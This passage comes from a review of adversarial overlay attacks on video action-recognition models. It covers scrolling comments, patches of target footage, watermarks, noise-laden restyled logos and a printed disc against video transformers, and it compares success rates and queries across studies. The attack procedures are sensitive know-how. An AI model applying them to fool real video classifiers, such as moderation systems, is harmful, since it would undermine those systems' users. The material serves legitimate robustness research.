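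Before the main experiment, Chen and colleagues tested different numbers of comments, text heights, values of λ and fonts on the C3D model. They used 101 videos from UCF-101, one for each action, all of which the model had classified correctly. Each video accounts for about one percentage point of the fooling rate.

The number of comments made a clear difference. These results are for text 8 pixels high.

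| Comments | Fooling rate | Occluded area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.3% | 4.1% | 9,084 |
| 3 | 72.3% | 5.5% | 8,089 |
| 4 | 79.2% | 7.3% | 7,005 |
| 5 | 79.2% | 8.9% | 7,292 |
| 6 | 73.3% | 10.0% | 8,233 |

Six comments do worse than four, even though more comments disturb more of the picture. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the ban on overlaps. Going from four comments to six raises the number of pairs from six to fifteen, and a single overlapping pair spoils the whole arrangement. The comments are also long compared with the picture, so moving them up or down is almost the only way to keep them apart.

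In principle, six comments should work at least as well as four, because the agent could hide the spare two beyond the left edge. It did not manage this consistently, which suggests that the search is the limit, rather than what six comments can do to the model. An attacker willing to let comments overlap could probably get a higher fooling rate than the table shows.

The fooling rate also rose and then fell as text height increased, from 78.2% at 7 pixels to 82.1% at 11 and 76.2% at 13. Chen and colleagues chose four comments with text 9 pixels high, accepting a fooling rate of 80.2% to reduce the occluded area from 9.2% at 11 pixels to 7.6%.

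The weight λ hardly mattered, as the arithmetic above suggests. Across five values from 0.00001 to 0.1, the fooling rate stayed between 76.2% and 80.2%, a difference of about four videos. The highest value gave the lowest rate, perhaps because the agent then optimized slightly more for separating the comments.

The attack's success rate varied across the five fonts tested, all from the DejaVu family. The ordinary serif font gave 80.2%, the ordinary sans-serif 78.2% and a fixed-width version 76.2%, but the two condensed fonts gave only 69.3% and 67.3%. The condensed fonts covered more of the video, about 9% compared with 7.6% for the serif, so greater coverage is evidently not enough to fool the model more often. The paper offers no explanation, and with one run per font it is hard to say whether the letter shapes matter or the narrower text led to more overlaps.

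### Main results

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues drew two correctly classified videos per action from each test set, which makes 202 for UCF-101 and 102 for HMDB-51. (The percentages for LRCN on HMDB-51 fit 98 videos better than 102. That model was wrong on most clips, so some actions may not have had two usable ones.)

| Dataset | Model | Fooling rate | Occluded area | Occluded area in salient region | Average queries |
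|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | C3D | 90.1% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 4,273 |
| UCF-101 | LRCN | 99.5% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 1,673 |
| UCF-101 | I3D-Slow | 96.5% | 5.8% | 1.9% | 1,673 |
| HMDB-51 | C3D | 91.2% | 6.4% | 1.5% | 3,122 |
| HMDB-51 | LRCN | 99.0% | 4.8% | 0.7% | 980 |
| HMDB-51 | I3D-Slow | 99.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 949 |

The identical query counts for LRCN and I3D-Slow on UCF-101 may be a coincidence or a copying error.

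C3D was the most resistant of the three models, but it still mislabeled 182 of the 202 UCF-101 videos. It was also the most accurate, but three networks of different designs are too few to tell whether accuracy or design explains its resistance.

Four lines of text 9 pixels high that run across a frame of 112 by 112 pixels would cover 32% of the picture. The average occluded area can be 7.5% only if much of the text lies outside the frame or if the measure counts only the strokes of the letters and not the gaps between them. The paper does not say which. If it counts only strokes, the comments disturb much more than 7.5% of the picture, because the gaps within a line of text are too narrow to show much of the scene. That would affect both how a viewer experiences the video and how a network with small filters processes it.

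The 90.1% success rate is hard to square with the tuning run, which used the same model and settings but fooled the model on 80.2% of 101 videos, with 6,718 queries on average instead of 4,273. If the runs differed only in the random choice of videos, a gap this large would arise about 2% of the time. The tuning sample may have been unlucky, or something the paper doesn't mention may have changed between the runs. Tuning and testing on the same test set, which can inflate results, can't explain this gap because the tuning videos gave the lower success rate.

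### What happened when other teams ran it

Three later papers compared their own attacks with the comment attack: the paper by Jiang and colleagues, the LogoStyleFool paper by Cao, Zhao and colleagues, and its follow-up by an overlapping team, *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024). All three ran the comment attack on a C3D model with UCF-101 and with access to the model's scores.

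| Run | Fooling rate | Occluded area | Average queries | Videos | Model accuracy | Query limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, main | 90.1% | 7.5% | 4,273 | 202 | 85.9% | not stated |
| Chen and colleagues, tuning | 80.2% | 7.6% | 6,718 | 101 | 85.9% | not stated |
| Jiang and colleagues | 70.9% | 6.9% | 4,222 | 101 | 86.3% | 10,000 |
| Cao, Zhao and colleagues | 83% | 7.5% | 4,612 | 100 | 83.5% | 300,000 |
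| Tang and colleagues | 94% | 7.3% | 2,228 | 100 | 83.5% | 300,000 |

The lowest figure, 70.9%, has the clearest explanation. Jiang and colleagues used three comments instead of four because they adjusted each attack to cover about as much of the video as their own. Chen and colleagues got almost the same result, 72.3%, with three comments in their tuning experiment. About half of the remaining difference from 90.1% is the unexplained gap between the tuning run and the main run.

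Jiang and colleagues also set a lower query limit, of 10,000. Chen and colleagues must have allowed more than that in at least some runs, because a variant of their attack with a different search method averaged 10,473 queries on this model. A lower limit makes slow attacks fail that would otherwise have succeeded, but it probably accounts for only part of the difference. If each of Jiang and colleagues' failed attacks used all 10,000 queries, their successful ones took about 1,850 on average. Most successes therefore came early, and many of the failed attacks might have failed even with a higher limit.

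They also updated the agent differently against C3D, using batches of 20 instead of 500. With 10,000 queries, this allows 500 updates instead of 20, but each update is noisier because it uses far fewer samples. Nobody has tested the two batch sizes on the same videos, so it is unclear which is better.

The query limit is not a plausible cause of the 83% that Cao, Zhao and colleagues report, because they allowed 300,000 queries and the attack used fewer than 5,000 on average. But their runs stopped when the reward stopped improving, so an agent that had settled on a poor arrangement would have stopped with most of its queries unused. They say they increased the batch size and the number of steps to make the comparison fair, but don't give the values they used for the comment attack.

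The model weights are another possibility. Two networks with the same design and similar accuracy can misclassify different videos under attack, because each training run ends with different parameters. Chen and colleagues seem to have reused trained models from an earlier project, since *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports the same UCF-101 accuracies for C3D and LRCN to two decimal places. The other teams used different weights. The design may differ too, since Cao, Zhao and colleagues cite the original C3D network and Chen and colleagues do not.

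Different weights cannot fully explain the difference in results, though. Cao, Zhao and colleagues report the same C3D accuracy as Tang and colleagues to the second decimal place, so the two groups may well have attacked the same network. They also used the same number of videos and the same query limit. Yet the comment attack's success rate went from 83% to 94%, with half as many queries. Random selection of 100 videos would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time.

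The success rate of a watermark attack that both papers ran with its default settings rose even more, from 46% to 69%. This suggests a shared cause, such as an easier set of videos in the second paper or a change in how the team prepared the clips. But the success rate of the team's own LogoStyleFool attack fell slightly, from 97 or 98% to 94%, which an easier set of videos would not explain. On the I3D model, the comment attack's success rate barely changed (82% and 81%).

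The two groups may also have sampled frames differently. Jiang and colleagues took 16 consecutive frames from a random point in each video. If Chen and colleagues spread theirs over the whole clip, the frames their model received differed more from each other, while the comments still moved just as little from one frame to the next. No one has measured whether this makes the attack easier or harder.

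The runs support a success rate of about 70 to 95% for C3D on UCF-101, depending on the number of comments and on details that the papers only partly report, so the 90.1% is not a fixed property of the attack. In all four groups of runs, by partly independent teams, a few white captions changed the label on most videos, and the reported occluded area was never above 8%.

### Other models and larger datasets

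Chen and colleagues also tried the attack on Kinetics-400, but they report only that the results were similar. Jiang and colleagues later gave figures for three models on this dataset. The attack fooled their C3D, which is 54.3% accurate, on 90.3% of videos; a network called Non-local, which is 74.8% accurate, on 73.7%; and TPN, which is 77.3% accurate, on 64.9%. The attack worked less often on the more accurate models.

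Tang and colleagues got a result that complicates this pattern when they attacked C3D and I3D on four datasets, including Kinetics-700, a larger version of Kinetics-400 with 700 actions.

| Dataset | C3D accuracy | C3D fooling rate | I3D accuracy | I3D fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 83.5% | 94% | 61.7% | 81% |
| HMDB-51 | 66.8% | 97% | 47.9% | 90% |
| Kinetics-400 | 59.5% | 84% | 71.8% | 76% |
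| Kinetics-700 | 44.7% | 87% | 67.7% | 78% |

I3D was harder to fool on all four datasets. It was the more accurate model on the two Kinetics datasets and the less accurate one on the other two, so the network's design seems to have mattered more than its accuracy in these tests.

The number of comments that works best also depends on frame size. Jiang and colleagues used frames of 112 by 112 pixels for C3D and 224 by 224 for TPN, with text 9 pixels high in both cases. The same letters take up a quarter as much of the larger frames and leave more room between lines. On UCF-101, six comments covered 4.3% of the picture and fooled TPN on 82.1% of the videos, although six had been too many for C3D. On Kinetics-400, the attack on TPN used twelve comments, which covered 7.2% of the picture, and took 5,966 queries on average.

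None of these four papers tested an attack on a video transformer, now the most accurate type of model. The most accurate model they tested on Kinetics-400 was TPN, at 77.3%.

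## Attacks with logos, watermarks and pieces of other videos

Scrolling comments can make a model give a wrong label, but rarely one the attacker has chosen. Cao, Zhao and colleagues adapted the comment attack to aim for a chosen label. Against C3D on UCF-101, it succeeded on 16% of the videos, with an average of nearly 33,000 queries per video. When a search stopped improving, the score of the chosen label was usually still close to zero. Tang and colleagues repeated the test and got a success rate of 8%.

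White captions probably struggle to make a model output a chosen action because they contain nothing that resembles it. They can weaken the evidence for the true action, such as "surfing", enough for another label to win, but they do little to raise the score of a particular target, such as "billiards". Cao, Zhao and colleagues instead blame the small number of options that the agent can explore, but four comments allow about 10²⁶ arrangements, and larger batches of guesses hardly helped. Attackers have raised the target's score with real footage of the desired action and with optimised noise, but both make the inserted content look less ordinary.

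### Rectangles of real footage

Jiang and colleagues begin with a video that already gets the desired label. To make a model call a surfing video "billiards", the attacker takes a video that the model labels "billiards" and copies rectangles from it into the same positions in the surfing video:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · x_target,

where M is the mask, x the surfing video and x_target the billiards video. The team calls the method STDE, for spatial-temporal differential evolution.

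The attacker doesn't choose any colours, so there are far fewer values to search. In a clip of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels, a patch covering 5% of each frame contains about 30,000 colour values. STDE uses at most one rectangle per frame, with four coordinates and an on/off value for whether it appears, so the whole clip needs 80 numbers.

STDE needs only the winning label because it starts with patches that already fool the model and shrinks them. Such patches always exist in principle, since patches that covered every frame completely would reproduce the billiards video.

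A fitness function ranks the attempts, and lower values are better:

g(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖₀ − λ · I, if the model outputs the desired label,

g(x′) = ∞, if it does not.

The first term counts the changed pixels. I is the area shared by the rectangles in different frames, and λ is 1. The second term favours rectangles that stay in roughly the same place, because several frames from one part of the billiards video can show movement as well as appearance.

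The search keeps 15 candidates, each with its own rectangles and frame switches. To make a new candidate, it combines the best one with two others, i and j, which it picks at random:

P_new = P_best + γ · (P_i − P_j),

K_new = K_best AND (K_i OR K_j).

P stands for the coordinates and K for the frame switches, and γ is 1. Suppose a rectangle's left edge is at pixel 20 in the best candidate and at 35 and 31 in the other two. The new edge is then at 20 + (35 − 31) = 24. These steps shrink as the candidates become more alike.

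The rule for frames can only remove them, which pushes the search towards fewer frames. For example, if the best candidate uses frames 1, 2, 4 and 5, candidate i uses 1 and 5, and candidate j uses only 2, the new candidate uses 1, 2 and 5.

A second step, which the paper calls crossover, randomly adds −1, 0 or 1 to each coordinate. It also flips one frame switch in untargeted attacks and two in targeted ones, so a frame the search has dropped can come back. The model then labels the new video, which uses one query. The new candidate replaces the worst of the 15 if it has a lower fitness value. For targeted attacks, Jiang and colleagues raised the query limit from 10,000 to 50,000.

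### What the 100% success rate costs

STDE had a fooling rate of 100% in every combination of model, dataset and goal in the main experiment. The table gives the occluded area and the average number of queries.

| Dataset | Model | Area, untargeted | Area, targeted | Queries, untargeted | Queries, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | C3D | 4.06% | 18.7% | 2,600 | 2,700 |
| UCF-101 | Non-local | 0.70% | 9.33% | 2,620 | 2,820 |
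| UCF-101 | TPN | 3.64% | 9.41% | 2,730 | 2,850 |
| Kinetics-400 | C3D | 2.06% | 26.1% | 1,800 | 8,310 |
| Kinetics-400 | Non-local | 1.03% | 7.02% | 2,783 | 3,751 |
| Kinetics-400 | TPN | 6.14% | 20.0% | 2,798 | 3,677 |

The perfect success rate follows largely from the design, because the search starts with successful videos and never accepts a failure. The occluded area is more informative. Making the model predict a chosen label requires covering about 3 to 13 times as much area as making it predict any wrong label.

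For C3D on UCF-101, choosing which frames to patch reduces the average patch area from 24.9% to 18.7% of the frame, but makes the inserted footage less steady. An average of 18.7% is a square of about 48 by 48 pixels if the patch appears in every frame. If it appears in only half of them, it covers 37% of each of those frames, or about 68 by 68 pixels, and a viewer would see a large piece of billiards footage flashing in and out of the surfing video.

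The footage matters more than STDE's search method. When the team replaced it with random noise or blocks of a single colour, the targeted attack could not find a starting point. They also tested a version of PatchAttack, which Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues developed for photographs in 2020, with footage of the desired action. It places patches by reinforcement learning, and it reached 82.1% on C3D with 25% of the video covered. Cao, Zhao and colleagues got 6% from PatchAttack with coloured rectangles instead of footage, but their patches covered only 6.3% of the video, so patch size may explain some of the gap.

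The attacker doesn't need access to the model's training data. Jiang and colleagues also took patches from ten YouTube videos, and the patch areas were about the same for C3D and somewhat smaller for the other two models in targeted attacks.

If a quarter of a video shows billiards, "billiards" is arguably a defensible label, as "car" was in the Google study. This argument is weaker for untargeted attacks on the Non-local network, which needed only about 1% of the picture.

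The shape of the patches also seems to matter. The team used their search to place the white comments described in the previous section, which beat the original comment attack by 5.9 points in untargeted attacks. (The paper's text gives 6.9 points, which does not match its table.) In targeted attacks, the white comments succeeded on only 17.8% of the videos, despite covering 23.4% of the picture. Filling the letters with footage of the desired action raised the success rate to only 23.8%. Rectangles of the same footage always worked and covered less of the picture. Perhaps the thin strokes of a letter are too narrow to show a recognisable piece of a scene.

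### How the patches look to viewers

Jiang and colleagues argue that small patches on scattered frames are hard to notice. They support this with SSIM, a measure of how similar two images are in structure, where 1 means identical. STDE's untargeted videos scored 0.978, and the comment attack's scored 0.864. But SSIM compares pixels and doesn't measure whether a viewer would find a rectangle of unrelated footage odd.

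The best evidence on how natural these altered videos look comes from an online survey in *LocalStyleFool* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2024). *LocalStyleFool* also presents its own attack, which changes the colours and textures of whole regions, such as a playing field, instead of adding an overlay. In the survey, 97 people gave usable ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Naturalness averaged 2.32 for STDE's videos and 3.60 for unaltered ones. Smoothness within and between frames averaged 1.91 for STDE's videos and 3.92 for unaltered ones.

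Participants also compared STDE's videos with those from the team's own attack. 6.2% thought only STDE's video was real, and another 10.3% thought both were. The other 83.5% judged STDE's video fake.

The survey's designers had a rival attack to promote, and the averages do not separate small untargeted patches from large targeted ones. Even so, the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the claim that STDE is hard to notice. The survey did not include scrolling comments, so it doesn't show whether they look more natural than STDE.

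### Watermarks

Adv-watermark, which Jia, Wei and colleagues designed for photographs in 2020, overlays familiar watermarks such as semi-transparent school badges and trademarks. It searches for a position and opacity by basin hopping, which alternates random jumps with small local improvements.

The attack rarely makes a model output a label the attacker has chosen. When Cao, Zhao and colleagues applied it to UCF-101, targeted attacks succeeded on only 1 or 2% of the videos and untargeted attacks on 46 to 48%. Tang and colleagues later got higher untargeted rates, between 56% and 79% across four datasets, but their targeted rates never exceeded 4%.

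Both teams suspect that transparency is the main problem. A faint badge looks ordinary because most of the original picture shows through, but its transparency also limits how much it can change the model's input. An ordinary school badge also contains nothing that resembles the action the attacker wants the model to predict.

### Building a logo around a label

LogoStyleFool, an attack by Cao, Zhao and colleagues, tries to put evidence for the desired label into a logo. It works in three stages and requires access to the model's scores.

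In the first stage, the attacker makes several "style images". They start with a small image of random colours, enlarge it to the size of the video and submit it to the model. Then they change individual values, keeping each change that raises the score of the desired label, until the model gives the image that label. The image doesn't have to be recognisable to a person. The team makes five style images for each video, which takes about 2,500 queries. For an untargeted attack, the first random image almost always works, because the model gives it a label other than the video's correct one.

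A technique called style transfer then redraws a logo in the colours and textures of a style image. It looks for a picture that minimises

λ_c · L_content + λ_s · L_style + λ_tv · L_tv.

The content term keeps the shapes close to the logo's. The style term brings the textures close to the style image's, and the last term penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The logos come from a public collection of more than 600,000, each 32 by 32 pixels. The team removed logos that were transparent or mostly white and picked 100 of the rest at random. Logos with letters tended to look the most natural after restyling.

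In the second stage, an LSTM agent like the one in the comment attack chooses a logo, a style image, a size and a position. There are about 18 million combinations in a frame of 112 by 112 pixels. The agent tries to maximise the reward

R = log p(t) − 0.004 · area − 0.2 · distance,

where p(t) is the model's score for the desired label t, the area is in pixels, and the distance runs from the logo to the nearest corner of the picture.

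Suppose a logo of 24 by 24 pixels sits exactly in a corner and gives the desired label a score of 0.01:

R = −4.61 − 2.30 − 0 = −6.91.

A logo of 32 by 32 pixels, 10 pixels from the corner, raises the score to 0.2:

R = −1.61 − 4.10 − 2.00 = −7.71.

The agent earns a higher reward for the first logo, although the second gives the desired label a score 20 times as high. The comment attack's penalty for overlaps was too small to matter, but these penalties lead the agent to choose a small logo near a corner even when that makes the attack much less likely to succeed.

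The third stage adds noise to the logo. The attacker picks a random wave pattern, tries adding it to and subtracting it from the logo's pixels, and keeps whichever version raises the score of the desired label. They repeat this with new patterns until the label changes or the queries run out. This stage uses about nine-tenths of the queries in targeted attacks. The team tested two ways of limiting the noise. One caps the change to any single pixel value at 0.1. If values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about 25 of 255 levels, or three times the limit in VCR-Bench.

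### How much of the success comes from the logo

Most of LogoStyleFool's success in targeted attacks comes from the noise, which raised its success rate on C3D from 8 or 9% to between 49 and 58%. Without the noise, the logo did worse than the comments, which had a success rate of 16%.

In untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do, the logo without noise fooled C3D on about 80% of the videos, and adding the noise raised this to 97 or 98%. The noise is therefore usually unnecessary for these attacks, though targeted attacks depend on it heavily.

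The style images help too. Targeted success fell from 49% to 29%, even with noise, when the team used random style images instead of ones that the model gave the desired label. The team did not test noise with an unaltered logo, so it is unclear how much redrawing the logo helps.

Keeping the logo small and near a corner somewhat lowers the attack's success rate. Without the penalty on size, the average logo in targeted attacks grew from 647 to 977 pixels. Without the penalty on distance, the logo's distance from the nearest corner grew from about 14 to 37 pixels. Removing either penalty roughly doubled the success rate before the noise stage, from 9% to 17% or 19%. After the noise stage, the gain was only 4 to 6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance in a test on 100 videos.

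### Is a logo with noise still ordinary content?

The noise is modest on average. In one version of the attack, the typical change to a pixel value inside the logo is about 16 of 255 levels in targeted attacks and less than 2 in untargeted ones, again if values run from 0 to 1. Many viewers would probably not notice a change of 16 levels on a colourful emblem, although they might on a plain background. The noise can also differ from frame to frame, so the logo may shimmer slightly.

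The logo's size and appearance are more likely to look unusual. An area of 647 pixels is a square of about 25 by 25, nearly a quarter of the frame's width and height. A logo with the same proportions would be about 245 pixels high on a high-definition screen, which is large for a channel's logo. Style transfer also changes the colours and textures, so viewers would see a strange emblem instead of a brand they know. The team considers this an advantage because it makes the logos more varied and harder to detect, but it weakens the claim that the content is familiar.

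In targeted attacks, therefore, the norm-bounded noise added to the logo seems to fool the model, rather than the logo's ordinary content. Cao, Zhao and colleagues say that similar noise on comments or blocks of solid colour would be obvious enough to alarm a human reviewer. The logo helps mainly because people might not mind the noise there.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 100 participants, recruited online and split into two groups. One group rated how natural 15 altered and 15 unaltered videos looked, without knowing which were which, and gave both kinds similar ratings. The other group saw pairs of videos and knew which one was altered. They gave more than half of the altered videos the best rating, which meant that the logo did not affect the content at all.

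In another test, participants rated how hard it was to notice "an anomalous element", where 5 meant very hard. Videos with a logo near a corner averaged 4.2, and videos with a logo in the centre averaged 2.7. This test comes closer than saliency software to measuring whether people find a logo suspicious, because someone who sees a logo and thinks it normal might well not call it anomalous. Participants also watched unaltered videos, but the paper gives no average for these, so 4.2 is hard to judge.

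These ratings are better than STDE's, although different people gave them and answered different questions. If many of the logo videos came from untargeted attacks, they may have contained little or no noise, so the ratings may not apply to attacks that force a chosen label.

### The successor attack

The logos in these surveys came from SLA (Stylized Logo Attack), which Tang and colleagues built on LogoStyleFool. SLA keeps the three stages but makes changes in small squares, both when creating the style images and when adding the noise. It also uses the same noise in every frame, which should prevent shimmering.

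SLA produced the chosen label on 65% of UCF-101 videos with C3D, using about 9,300 queries per video. When the team reran LogoStyleFool, it succeeded on 44% with about 23,000 queries per video. SLA did less well on Kinetics-400, succeeding on 39% of videos with C3D and 33% with I3D. Without the noise, SLA succeeded on at most 14% of videos in each of four datasets.

Removing the size penalty lowered SLA's success rate on UCF-101 from 65% to 58%, and removing the distance penalty lowered it to 62%. Keeping the logo in a corner therefore seems to reduce the success rate little, if at all, when the noise accounts for most of the attack's success.

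A comparison with Sparse-RS also suggests that, overall, disguising the patch as a logo makes little difference to the success rate. The patch version of Sparse-RS places a square of optimised colours anywhere in the picture and makes no attempt to look natural. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, targeted attacks had an average success rate of 54% with Sparse-RS and 53% with SLA, using patches of about the same size. The paper presents SLA as the stronger attack, and it did do better on UCF-101, but for C3D on Kinetics-400 the plain patch succeeded on 59% of the videos and the logo on 39%.

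The next table lists targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101. Different teams measured these figures on separately trained models, so small differences mean little.

| Inserted content | Attacker sees | Success | Occluded area | Average queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-transparent watermark | Scores | 2% | 4.4% | 824 | Cao, Zhao and colleagues |
| Restyled logo without noise | Scores | 8–9% | 5.2% | 1,900–2,700 | Cao, Zhao and colleagues |
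| White comments | Scores | 16% | 6.3% | 32,886 | Cao, Zhao and colleagues |
| White comments, placed by evolution | Label only | 17.8% | 23.4% | 3,410 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Comments filled with target footage | Label only | 23.8% | 23.4% | 3,265 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Restyled logo with noise | Scores | 49–58% | 5.2% | About 26,000 | Cao, Zhao and colleagues |
| Undisguised patch (Sparse-RS) | Scores | 57% | 5.0% | 14,013 | Tang and colleagues |
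| Restyled logo with noise (SLA) | Scores | 65% | 4.9% | 9,288 | Tang and colleagues |
| Rectangles of target footage (STDE) | Label only | 100% | 18.7% | 2,700 | Jiang and colleagues |

No attack in the table that uses plain text or an unmodified logo succeeds on even a quarter of the videos. STDE has the highest success rate and needs little access to the model, but it covers almost a fifth of the video with unrelated footage. The logo attacks cover far less, but they need the model's scores, several times as many queries as STDE, and noise designed for that model and video.

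### Attacks on video transformers

None of these experiments used a video transformer, and very few overlay attacks on such models have been published. *Diffusion Patch Attack With Spatial-Temporal Cross-Evolution for Video Recognition* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2024) presents another patch attack on video recognition, but *Across Viewpoints and Time* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest results on recent transformers.

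The TARA attack uses a printed disc that someone could stick to an object in front of the camera. One pattern has to work in every video and from every angle, so the researchers tracked a flat surface through each training clip and drew the disc on it in the right perspective, behind any hands that passed in front. They had white-box access to the model. They first adjusted the pattern to make the model's internal representations of different attacked videos more like each other and less like those of the clean videos. Then they adjusted it further to lower the score of the correct action.

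The table gives TARA's fooling rates on clips from Something-Something V2, a collection of short videos of people handling objects. The attacker had not used these clips to make the pattern.

| Model | Black disc | Random pattern | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 5.6% | 4.9% | 34.7% |
| VideoMAE | 10.8% | 1.8% | 17.7% |
| InternVideo2 | 2.9% | 0.3% | 25.7% |

The optimised pattern clearly matters for V-JEPA 2 and InternVideo2, but for VideoMAE, a black disc alone produces more than half of the effect. The attack also worked when the patterned disc was printed and attached to real objects, fooling V-JEPA 2 on 28.2% of the newly filmed clips.

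These rates are far below STDE's 100%, but they do not show that transformers resist overlays better, because STDE designs new patches for each video and checks each attempt against the model, while TARA has to prepare one pattern for videos it has never processed. TARA is also untargeted, and its colourful disc is not designed to look like ordinary content. TARA therefore shows that a limited patch can fool current transformers, but not that an attacker can make them give a chosen label using something viewers would accept as normal.

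Standard tests don't fill this gap. VCR-Bench tests many transformers, and its targeted attacks succeeded on 66% of the videos for VideoMAEv2 and 69% for UniFormerV2. But none of the 14 attacks that Plinskiy and colleagues list is a logo, a comment overlay or an adversarial patch.

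## Why a small overlay changes the predicted action

The meaning of the words in the bullet-screen attack is unlikely to mislead the models, because they were trained to recognise actions rather than read text. A model might still associate letters with kinds of video that often have captions, such as cooking tutorials. Replacing the letters with meaningless strokes would test this, but none of the attack papers included this test.

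The comments may also hide something the model needs, add edges and movement unlike those in the training videos, or draw the model's response away from the action. Or the model may already have relied on weak cues. More than one of these explanations may be true.

### Does the overlay hide the evidence?

If overlays worked only by hiding parts of the video, larger ones would work better, and their colour and shape would not matter. In a comparison relevant to this, Chen and colleagues replaced the comments with one white square and used reinforcement learning to choose its position and opacity. They also tested the comments with two other placement methods, random placement and basin hopping, the search method that the watermark attack uses.

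| Dataset | Model | Comments, reinforcement learning | Comments, random | Comments, basin hopping | White square | Area of comments (reinforcement learning) | Area of square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | C3D | 90.1% | 68.8% | 65.8% | 73.3% | 7.5% | 16.9% |
| UCF-101 | LRCN | 99.5% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| UCF-101 | I3D-Slow | 96.5% | 89.6% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 5.8% | 14.6% |
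| HMDB-51 | C3D | 91.2% | 83.3% | 81.4% | 92.2% | 6.4% | 13.5% |
| HMDB-51 | LRCN | 99.0% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 96.9% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| HMDB-51 | I3D-Slow | 99.0% | 98.0% | 91.1% | 100.0% | 4.8% | 11.5% |

In every row, the square covers more than twice as much of the video as the comments do, although the paper describes them as having the same area. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the comments being more scattered, but scattering an overlay does not change its area. Perhaps the square matched the full size of the text, including the parts outside the frame or the gaps between letters.

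On UCF-101, the comments fooled C3D more often than the square while covering less than half the area, which is hard to explain if overlays work only by hiding part of the video. But on HMDB-51, the square fooled C3D and I3D-Slow more often than the comments did, by about one video in each case.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the letters, because four comments can disturb four places and give the agent 12 values to adjust, while the square disturbs one place and has a single position and opacity. Testing four plain white bars of the same total area would have shown whether the letters matter or only the number of pieces.

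Other results also count against hiding as the main cause. The comments covered at most 2.5% of the salient region in any of the six tests, although software that predicts where people look may not pick out what the model needs. The adversarial border covered none of the picture and still brought accuracy down to 2%, so a model can fail with the whole scene in view. (That border came from white-box optimisation, so it proves little about white letters.)

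In *On Occlusions in Video Action Detection*, Modi, Vineet and Rawat (2024) studied models that must locate a person as well as name the action. Pasting a cat into the background, away from the person, lowered performance by about 30%. Covering more of the background made little further difference in their main tests, but in a preliminary experiment performance dropped most when they masked the background completely. The background evidently contains useful information too, so an overlay may hide some of it even if the person stays visible.

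Hiding part of the picture probably plays some role. When Jiang and colleagues filled their patches with a single colour or random noise instead of footage from another video, the area needed for untargeted attacks on C3D rose by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 4%. A plain block adds little to the picture except its outline, so a larger one presumably works mostly by covering things up.

### Edges and movement

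White letters add a lot of edge for their area. The square on UCF-101 covered 16.9% of a 112 by 112 frame, or about 46 by 46 pixels, so its outline was about 184 pixels long. The comments covered 7.5%, or about 940 pixels. If that figure counts only the letter strokes, and the strokes are one or two pixels wide, their outlines total between 900 and 1,900 pixels, five to ten times as much as the square's. Small convolutional filters respond to local edges, so the extra edge could explain why comments need less area.

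*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested, on photographs, models related to CLIP, a network that learns from pictures paired with text. Transformers did substantially better than convolutional networks when the obstruction was spread out, as with a grid or simulated rain. This may be because a transformer can draw on the clear parts of the picture, while a convolutional network's small filters pick up the obstruction.

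Similar evidence exists for video transformers. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's internal representation changes when part of the video is hidden, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical representations. In one test they swept a grey square across the frame, and in another they blanked out scattered blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long.

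By a rough comparison of the fitted trends, enlarging the grey square from 1% to 25% of the frame lowers similarity by about 0.05 for VideoMAEv2, whereas increasing the scattered gaps from 10% to 25% lowers it by about 0.11. For V-JEPA 2.1, a newer model, the figures are 0.03 and 0.07. Scattered gaps therefore seem to disturb these models more than a compact square does, but the gaps also flicker, which may explain part of the difference.

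How much a model's representation changes does not always show whether its predicted label will change. With half of the blocks missing, VideoPrism's representation kept a similarity above 0.98 to the original, but the model's accuracy fell to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1 still named 46.1% of the actions correctly, although its representation changed more.

Movement has a clearer effect. In *Revealing the unseen* (2023), Grover, Vineet and Rawat cut 50 objects out of photographs and pasted them onto UCF-101 videos without searching for harmful positions. The table shows accuracy when the objects covered up to 20% of the frame.

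| Model | Type | No object | Still object | Moving object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(2+1)D | Convolutional | 88.3% | 79.3% | 45.3% |
| I3D | Convolutional | 89.1% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| MViTv2 | Transformer | 96.5% | 94.5% | 87.2% |
| VideoMAE | Transformer | 96.0% | 94.7% | 87.8% |

A moving object hides about as much of each frame as a still one, but it lowers I3D's accuracy by 32 points instead of 4. The drop depends heavily on how the object moves. In a separate breakdown, I3D's accuracy was 67.5% with a still object, 58.6% with one that moved in a straight line and 16.2% with one that jumped to a random place in every frame. Scrolling comments move slowly in a straight line, so their movement probably adds only a little to the attack's effect.

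The type of object pasted into the video can also matter. All three ordinary transformers did worst when the object was a person. VideoMAE's accuracy was 73.8% with a person and 85.2% with a motorcycle. A second person may count as evidence about the action, so the overlay may mislead the model as well as hide part of the scene. The convolutional networks showed no consistent pattern like this.

### What heat maps can show

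Chen et al. and Jiang et al. both used Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map of the areas that contribute most to a label. It adds together the outputs of a late layer in the network, weighting each one by how strongly the label's score responds to it. Researchers then enlarge the resulting coarse map to cover the frame.

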